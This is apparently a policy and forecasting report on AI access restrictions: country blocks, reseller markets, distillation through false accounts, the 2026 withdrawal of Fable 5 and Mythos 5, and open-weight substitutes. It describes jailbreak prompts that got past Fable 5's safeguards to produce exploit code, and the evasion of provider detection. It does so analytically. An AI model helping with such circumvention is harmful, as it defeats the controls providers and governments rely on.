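Adjusting for the error rates above lowers China's share to about 21 percent and the permitted countries' share to between 8 and 10 percent, so the gap remains. A legal Chinese alternative doesn't explain the gap either, because it appeared before the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023.

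Price (2025), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, reproduces the abstract of the version published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in April 2025. The abstract gives the same 12.6 percent and says use was 7.7 percent higher in restricted countries. The 7.7 is almost certainly in percentage points, since the preprint's regressions give a gap of 7.9 points for biomedical papers. The gap for the other fields was only 2.2 points.

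These results do not mean that a ban increases use, although the paper's subtitle suggests it. More than 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and everyone else. Chinese scientists have a strong reason to want help with written English, and that help shows in an abstract. An American who used ChatGPT to write code but wrote the abstract unaided would not be counted.

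Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. This is a better test, but it again compares China with a few neighbours, whose scientists may differ from China's in many ways besides the block.

Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between restricted and permitted countries from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 5 February 2023, a period when it had no major public rival. But the detector flagged only about 3 percent of biomedical abstracts in that period, not much more than it flagged among abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. Hardly anyone was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet, so even a perfectly effective block would have made no detectable difference.

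The study does suggest that, among Chinese scientists, the share who continued to use ChatGPT despite the block was probably at least half. If about 21 percent of Chinese preprints used ChatGPT, and 42 percent would have used it without the block, then half of the demand continued. Unrestricted demand in August 2023 is unlikely to have been much above 42 percent, since that is already about four times the level in countries with free access.

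That figure measures how many scientists used ChatGPT at least once, so someone who borrowed a colleague's account for ten minutes counts the same as a daily user. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds, or more motivated to find them because they need to publish in English.

### Blocks by location and by ownership

OpenAI's early block was easy to evade because it relied mainly on checking internet addresses and phone numbers when a user opened an account. According to Bao and colleagues, people could buy approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy services online soon after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI kept detecting traffic from China through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, so it took further measures against such traffic on 9 July 2024. The preprint's data end in March 2024,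 so they cannot show whether those measures worked.

In September 2025, Anthropic changed its block to cover any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever that company operates. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gave national security as its reason for refusing to serve Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries.

OpenAI and Google still decide access to most of their models by the customer's location. The Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), citing the Financial Times of 9 July 2026, says both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI services to the Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. This was legal because American export controls cover mainland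 China but not Singapore. The exceptions were a few frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. OpenAI said it forbids direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from permitted jurisdictions.

For a multinational, a location block mostly determines which office does the work. RNL Bio did something similar, but it had to send each Korean patient to a clinic in Japan or China. Companies that obey an ownership rule can't get around it by shifting work between offices, but they can buy from another American provider with looser terms or go to a reseller.

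### The resale market

Medical travel usually costs more than treatment at home. For example, Celltex's cells cost nearly twice as much in Cancún as in Houston, before flights and hotels. Blocked AI, however, can be cheaper than the official service. The Korean columnist 안 (2026) reports in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* that resellers in China offer American models at about a tenth of the list price.

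Several practices help to explain the discount. Some resellers and their customers share subscriptions, which cost the same however heavily a team uses them. In a joint advisory on the copying of American models, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe Chinese AI companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and spreading them across teams of developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) also reports the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, and says that AI labs bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. Resellers may therefore be able to charge a tenth of the usual price partly because they also sell their customers' data.

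The size of this market is uncertain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, based on one occupant's account, that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes rapid growth. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives a little over 10,800 servers in its summary, far fewer than in its headline. Even a reliable count of servers would not show how many people use them, since one server may pass on requests for a handful of people or for thousands.

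Resale also weakens the provider's control. The provider's safeguards still apply to each request, but closing an account penalises the reseller, and the customer can continue through another account. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed requests from AI labs with those of unrelated customers to make the labs harder to detect. Ordinary people who want a cheap chatbot thus help hide organised users, so casual circumvention may not be harmless.

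Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the legal tools to act against the resellers directly. If it used them, the price of resold access would probably rise, which would affect casual users most.

### False accounts and copied outputs

The best numbers on blocked use concern the users who are hardest to stop, labs accused of distilling other companies' models. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models, but since early 2026 American companies have accused Chinese labs of distilling American models on a large scale, through accounts the labs were not allowed to have.

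Anthropic has never offered Claude commercially in China, so all the use in the table got past its block.

| Period | Linked to | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | More than 16 million |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million |
| From May 2026 | Alibaba | Not reported | More than 151 million |

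All three counts come from Anthropic. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in the first row, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The second row's figures are from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, which took them from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. The last row comes from a news report by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd on Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The last two rows may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

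Such accounts are hard to spot one at a time. Those in the second row averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times. It traced some of the traffic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot.

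Anthropic tightened its checks on the types of account that the labs most often exploited and built better detection tools, so it may have found activity in the summer that it would have missed in the winter. The rising count therefore does not prove that the block was getting weaker. The counts are minimums because they exclude any activity that Anthropic failed to catch.

Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, because it competes with these labs and argues that their copying strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. Fortune (2026) questioned where the misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. That is a fair question about distillation, but it matters less here, because the exchanges got past a country block regardless of how the labs used the answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI also reported evasion, telling a committee of the US House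 of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

In September 2026 the American security agencies went further, naming six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's international name) and calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also reported that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5.

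The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have got the period wrong or merged separate campaigns. Forecasters should rely on the advisory for the general pattern, not the timing.

Organised users also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab that loses one account can switch to thousands of others, while a patient who loses access to a clinic may need months to find another.

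The agencies therefore advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data are less useful, and Anthropic is developing similar countermeasures. This can work only on a hosted model, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

### How much use continues

A forecaster can divide the service's use before the block among groups, estimate the share of each group's use that will continue, and add up the results:

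continuing share = sum over groups of (group's share of earlier use × share of that use that continues)

The ranges below are judgements, and the evidence behind them varies a great deal in quality.

| Group | Main evidence | Share of earlier use that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Age-verification laws; Italian searches for VPNs | 10 to 50 percent |
| Employees on company systems | Company bans on VPNs; Italian share prices | 0 to 20 percent |
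| Professionals who choose their own tools | ChatGPT in Chinese preprints | 50 to 100 percent |
| Organised actors | Anthropic's counts of false accounts | Close to 100 percent |

For casual users, the best measurement comes from American age-verification laws for pornography sites. After the laws took effect, people spent about 59 percent as much time on the restricted sites as before. That figure is probably too high for AI, because people can reach a pornography site with only a VPN, while an AI provider may also require a foreign phone number or payment card. A free service that requires no account would justify a higher estimate than the one in the table.

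The Gartner survey suggested that many employees ignore their organisation's bans on AI tools, so employees could be more persistent than the table implies. But those tools were still available in the country, so employees could reach them with just a browser. A country block adds another obstacle, and the company's lawyers and network managers help to enforce it.

As an invented example, suppose that casual users account for 60 percent of a service's use, employees for 25 percent, independent professionals for 14 percent and organised actors for 1 percent. If all of the organised use continues, the lowest values in the table imply that 14 percent of total earlier use continues after the block, and the highest values imply 50 percent. Casual users account for two-thirds of the gap between these estimates, so a forecaster interested in total use should study them first.

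But if the restriction is meant to stop organised actors, the uncertainty about casual users hardly matters. In this example the organised actors keep all of their use, and their share of traffic rises from 1 percent to between 2 and 7 percent. The block would still look like a success, because total use would fall by at least half.

The estimates should change with the design of the block. Checks on identity or payment mostly deter casual users, since an organised actor can spread the cost of false accounts over millions of requests. A long block gives resellers time to build a market, so an estimate from the first week may be too low for the second year. Price discourages medical travel, but it encourages use of a blocked service for as long as resellers can offer a discount. If providers limited how much a shared subscription could be used, resold access would become more expensive, and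 the share of casual users who get around the block would fall towards the bottom of its range.

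## Forecasting what replaces a withdrawn model

When a provider blocks a country, the model keeps running, and people there can reach it through a VPN or a reseller. When the provider withdraws the model from everyone, those routes close too, because resellers have nothing left to sell. Users must then wait for a substitute, and the wait has two parts:

wait for a group = time until an adequate substitute exists + time the group needs to start using it

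Either part can be close to zero. A programmer who loses the newest model can go back to last month's model within minutes. An attacker who needs an ability that only the newest model has may wait months for a rival model to match it. The best evidence on both parts comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

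Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials told Anthropic that the launch would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access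 to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening but kept its other models running.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

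Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned than before its withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Those requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, so some users were still getting a substitute after the withdrawal ended.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

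Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Administration officials gave Fox Business a second reason, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings.

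In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. A person close to the company told Fox Business that officials first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to such bypasses. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives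 and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the order.

One part of this dispute is testable, namely whether the bypassed Fable 5 could do anything that other models couldn't. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the test is easy to repeat, and the officials Fox Business quoted named no task that only the bypassed model could perform.

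If Anthropic's result is right, anyone who wanted to find those flaws had a substitute before Lutnick signed the letter, so the order did not delay them. Officials may have feared more broadly that a better bypass would release the abilities that had led Anthropic to limit Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. No other public model matched those abilities. Whether the order achieved anything therefore depends on which ability the government meant to withhold, and a forecaster should settle that before looking at user data.

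Users also had reason to think that the order might not last. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and that three of its published opinions held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Some users may have waited, as some Italians probably did during the ChatGPT ban.

### Did users move to Chinese models?

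For most users, the nearest substitute was another Anthropic model. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, reports in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) that after four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests on Vercel's marketplace for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. That is fast adoption for a new model, but most of Anthropic's customers there were still using Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was withdrawn, so they did not need a replacement.

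Even so, many commentators concluded that the order had pushed users to Chinese models. Their figures come from *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, an online analysis of daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Anthropic's share of the tokens fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the launch to 17.6 percent two weeks later, while the share of GLM, Zhipu's model family, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

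The same data support a different conclusion once the other Chinese developers are in the table.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens (percent) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
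| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |

The five Chinese developers together had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than in the week of the shutdown. Most of GLM's gain came from other Chinese models. MiniMax alone lost 4.3 points, more than Anthropic did, although nobody had withdrawn its models. The table omits developers that handled almost 5 percent of the tokens in the last week. Even if all of them were Chinese, the combined Chinese share would have risen by about 3 points at most.

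The comparison also overstates Anthropic's fall, because it starts in the week when Fable 5 was new and many people were trying it. Measured from the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points. Its traffic grew over that period, from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion, because the whole marketplace was growing.

Token counts put a rough limit on how much of GLM's growth could have come from Anthropic. GLM's new model handled about 2.1 trillion tokens in the last week of June, while Anthropic's traffic had fallen by 0.3 trillion since the launch week. If all of that lost traffic went to GLM, it would explain about 15 percent of GLM's growth. On a more generous estimate, Anthropic would have kept 20.7 percent of the growing market without the order and handled 1 trillion more tokens than it did. If all of those tokens went to GLM, they would explain just under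 half of its growth. This is not a strict ceiling, because Fable 5 might have gained still more had it stayed.

The starting figure of zero for GLM is also wrong, or at least misleading. The older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 percent of the marketplace. The published share seems to include only its successor, GLM-5.2.

The daily figures show that the release of GLM-5.2, rather than the shutdown of Fable 5, set off the increase. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, but developers could not use it through the marketplaces until 16 June, and the company published the weights on 17 June. From 13 to 15 June, the first three days without Fable 5, daily GLM traffic was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its usual level. It then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June. Some developers who lost Fable 5 may have been waiting for a Chinese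 model good enough to switch to, but they could have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

Chinese models often gain users this way without anyone restricting a rival. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* itself cites RAND figures showing that their share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. On OpenRouter, the shift was well under way months before the order. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Chinese models' share there at about 2 percent in mid-2025, and *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported in February that they were handling 61 percent of all tokens.

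GLM-5.2 also cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. It ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding tasks that take hours, according to the newsletter *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Developers had good reasons to try it in June whether or not Fable 5 was available.

### What one marketplace can show

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) notes that its figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out use of Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps or on the big American cloud platforms. Anyone can repeat the June calculation with the underlying data, which OpenRouter publishes. The results may differ a little because the June analysis counted only the tokens that users sent, while OpenRouter's rankings also count the tokens that models produce.

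Tokens are a poor measure of how much people rely on a model. In one comparison, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so counting tokens gives GLM-5.2 more than two and a half times the weight for the same work. Shares of tokens also differ widely from shares of spending. On Vercel's marketplace in June, Anthropic received 61 percent of spending for 32 percent of the tokens. Its share of spending was about the same in April and 65 percent in May. Models from open-weight developers handled 29 percent of the tokens in June, up from 11 percent in April, with DeepSeek accounting for most of the growth, but they received less than 4 percent of the spending.

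Vercel's data show that in the two weeks after GLM-5.2's release, the number of customers using it grew far faster than the number of tokens they sent. Many developers tried it, but most moved little work to it. The data from both marketplaces fit one analyst's prediction, reported by Reuters, of "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some tasks to GLM-5.2 and keep the rest where they were.

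By early September, more than two months after Fable 5 had returned, two GLM models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter and no Anthropic model was. If developers had used GLM only while Fable 5 was unavailable, GLM's use should have fallen back in July. More likely, price and quality were attracting users all along, although some developers may have switched in June and not switched back.

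The order may also have a slower effect that a month of traffic data cannot capture. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the government showed other countries it can cut off American models at any time without giving its reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that firms and governments abroad lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. They recommend open-weight models as one of several precautions for countries that have no frontier developer. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) thought the order might prove a one-off, but expected companies to prepare for losing part of their technology to a government decision. A company that has a spare model ready will switch faster next time, so the movement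 in June 2026 probably underestimates what would follow a second withdrawal.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5 for much ordinary programming. Replacing Mythos 5 for breaking into computers is much harder. Two government institutes have measured how close the open-weight models were to it in the summer of 2026.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's tests between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities in general, so open models do not seem unusually weak at hacking.

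The most detailed comparison concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. A week later, the British institute and CAISI, its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 recent flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. The other test is a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

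| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | About 76 percent |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete runs through the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 percent on ExploitBench.

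Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it finished its simulated attack once and completed just over half of it on average. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but that none had finished it. If the two simulations are similar, an open-weight model in July performed about as well as the best closed models had early in the year, which agrees with the institute's estimate of the lag.

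The evaluators gave the models initial access to a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network, so the results overstate what either kind of model would achieve against a company with competent defenses. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. An ordinary customer of a closed model would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

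This affects the harm ratio as well as the wait. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safeguards. A malicious user who switches to such a model may do more or less harm, depending on the task. The missing refusals matter most for flaws that weaker models can already find, while the missing ability matters most for the attacks that Kimi K3 failed to complete.

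Price will probably not slow users in switching to another model. Using the developers' advertised prices, the British institute estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launch, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. A small hospital can't run a system that large, although it could pay another company to host the model.

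A forecaster can estimate when an open-weight model will match a closed one by adding the lag between them to the closed model's release date. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. This assumes that the lag stays constant, although it shrank between 2025 and 2026. Forecasters can check the lag against each new open-weight release.

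### Commey's model of who is delayed

The date on which a substitute appears does not show who will have it first. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models a developer that withholds a model useful for both attack and defence. He compares "sophisticated adversaries", such as state agencies and organised criminals, with "distributed defenders", such as software maintainers and the security staff of ordinary organisations. Each group has a rate at which its members obtain an adequate substitute. The probability that a member has one after t years is:

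probability = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Commey sets the rate of finding a substitute at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders have a substitute after one year. The average wait is the inverse of the rate, about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

Withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find replacements at a higher rate than defenders do. After one year, 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still be waiting for a replacement, so publishing the model immediately would help defenders more, because it gives a larger share of them a new ability. Commey counts early access as more valuable than late access, and on his figures an adversary loses the equivalent of about 0.77 years of immediate use from withholding and a defender loses about 0.95.

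The comparison reverses if defenders are faster. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' abilities as to the defenders'. It can also reverse when adversaries are faster, if the model is much more useful to them. In one of Commey's cases, the adversaries' rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but release helps the adversaries slightly more because the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense.

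The rate for each group is the sum of the rates of all its routes, including theft, access through resellers, copying through distillation, and rival releases. This sum helps distinguish a country block from a full withdrawal. Suppose an attacker would need two months on average to find a reseller (a rate of 6 a year) and a year to get a comparable open-weight model (a rate of 1 a year). Under a country block, both routes stay open, so the rates add up to 7 a year and the average wait is under two months. If the provider withdraws the model from everyone, only the open-weight route remains and the average wait is a year. A full withdrawal also takes the model from every legitimate user, which is why providers rarely do it.

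Commey treats opportunistic attackers as a separate, third group. They would misuse a model if it were freely available, but lack the money or skill to look for one that isn't. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so withholding the model stops them, while releasing it gives them nearly the full benefit. The baseline assumes that keeping a model under control leaves only 4 percent of the opportunistic misuse that unrestricted release would bring. Therefore, even if adversaries switch to substitutes faster than defenders, it doesn't follow that the developer should publish the model. The loss to defenders may be smaller than the harm that withholding prevents among people who would never have found a substitute.

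When Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control was the best of four policies in 18 percent of them. It was best in 8 percent with narrower ranges of assumptions and in 32 percent with wider ranges. The answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumes, and these percentages are not probabilities.

The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are also assumptions. Commey chose them to illustrate the mechanism and notes that nobody has measured how long each group takes to obtain a substitute. Capable attackers may plausibly be faster, since they can buy stolen access and ignore licences, but the size of the gap is a guess.

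Two simplifications matter more for forecasting. The model assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but in practice a single open-weight release supplies both on the same day, as when Moonshot published Kimi K3. After that, the groups differ in how fast they can put the release to use, which depends on hardware, staff and permission from their employers. Commey tests such delays only in an extension.

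The model also assumes a constant rate, so a substitute is as likely to turn up in the first month as in the tenth. At an annual rate of 0.95, 21 percent of adversaries have one after three months and 61 percent after a year. The lag in the British tests suggests instead that almost nobody has a match for a frontier model after three months, and nearly everyone able to run one has it after twelve. Commey's curve is therefore probably too high at the start and too low at the end. It can still help show which group a restriction delays more, but the measured lag is a better starting point for forecasting a date.

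### Scientists switch slowly

Adoption can take much longer than a few weeks, even when good substitutes exist and nobody has withdrawn a model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model in the research itself, not just to polish the text, and did not merely mention one. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in the first half of 2026. By then, open-weight models also had a 44 percent share.

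Most of the recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models, while use of Meta's Llama fell from 12 percent in 2025 to under 9 percent in 2026. After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37 percent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9 percent of papers with no visible link to China. OpenAI's block on China may explain part of this gap, but so may language, price and familiarity, and Dunivin's data cannot separate their effects.

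Forecasters can use these figures as separate baselines for how much Chinese models would gain among scientists in China and elsewhere if no model were withdrawn.

### Estimating the wait for each group

The table estimates how long each group would take to replace a leading hosted model if its provider withdrew it worldwide. Each estimate combines the time until an adequate substitute exists with the time the group needs to adopt it. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that rival models stay available.

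| Group | Likely substitute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users and most businesses | An older model from the same provider, or a rival hosted model | Hours to days |
| Developers who choose models by price | A cheap open-weight model on a marketplace | Days, for part of their work |
| Scientists who chose the model as a research tool | Another model family | Months to years |
| Defenders who need the newest hacking abilities | A rival's restricted model, or an open-weight match | Weeks with government approval, otherwise four months or more |
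| Opportunistic attackers | A weaker model with poor safeguards | None for simple tasks; for the newest abilities, until someone offers an open-weight match cheaply |
| Capable attackers | An open-weight match, or a copy they stole or distilled earlier | Up to about seven months |

The assumption about rivals failed for some defenders in June 2026. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, the day approved organisations regained Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. A foreign security team on neither list had lost the best American model and could not get the next best. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. In the meantime, those teams could use Opus 4.8 or an open-weight model, which would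 have been enough for the flaws that Amazon's researchers had shown but not for the work that Anthropic had given them Mythos 5 to do.

The estimates of how long attackers would wait for a replacement are the least certain, because no one has observed an attacker losing access to a model and looking for another. The 18-day shutdown was too short to provide that evidence. Even at Commey's rate for capable adversaries, only about 5 percent would have found a match for Mythos 5 in that time. For abilities that no other model had, the order probably delayed attackers, but it delayed defenders for almost exactly as long.

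## Forecasting whether computing and developers move abroad

Users can switch to a foreign model only if some company has built one and has the computers to run it. A forecaster therefore also has to judge whether chips, data centres, staff, whole companies and finished model weights can move. Clinics rarely moved everything. Celltex, for instance, kept growing cells in Houston but injected them in Cancún. Similarly, since the United States began to limit sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, many Chinese AI developers have kept their engineers in China and run their models on chips in other countries.

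### Smuggled chips

The controls apply to chips above certain performance levels, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slower versions for the Chinese market, much as the Colorado clinic changed its product. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek relied on one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. The United States extended the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Companies in China that wanted the best chips then had to smuggle them, rent them abroad or wait for domestic ones.

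Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Criminal cases give only a lower limit. The network that the Justice Department broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 4,600 at an assumed price of $35,000 each. Fortune has valued another smuggling scandal at $2.5 billion, or about 71,000 chips at the same price.

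Trade records reveal some chip shipments that prosecutors miss. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. Some go to universities and some pass through South-East Asia. The report also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. That sum would buy about 130,000 chips, though some of them may never have gone on to China.

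Black-market prices are another clue. In November 2026, buyers could still get a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips on the black market, but it cost $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Downing attributes the surge in price to shortages in both of China's routes to Nvidia computing, renting abroad and buying the chips that the rules still allow.

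### Computing that Chinese firms rent abroad

Renting is probably the larger route. A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judged that rented computing is more than enough to train frontier models and meet most commercial needs. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require the chips themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have relied mainly on renting.

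The best available estimate of China's use of foreign computing comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The estimate is in H100-equivalents, where one equals the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. Foreign clouds provided China with about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the newspaper expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026. Each is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so together they equaled roughly 690,000 H100s, less than China was renting from foreign clouds.

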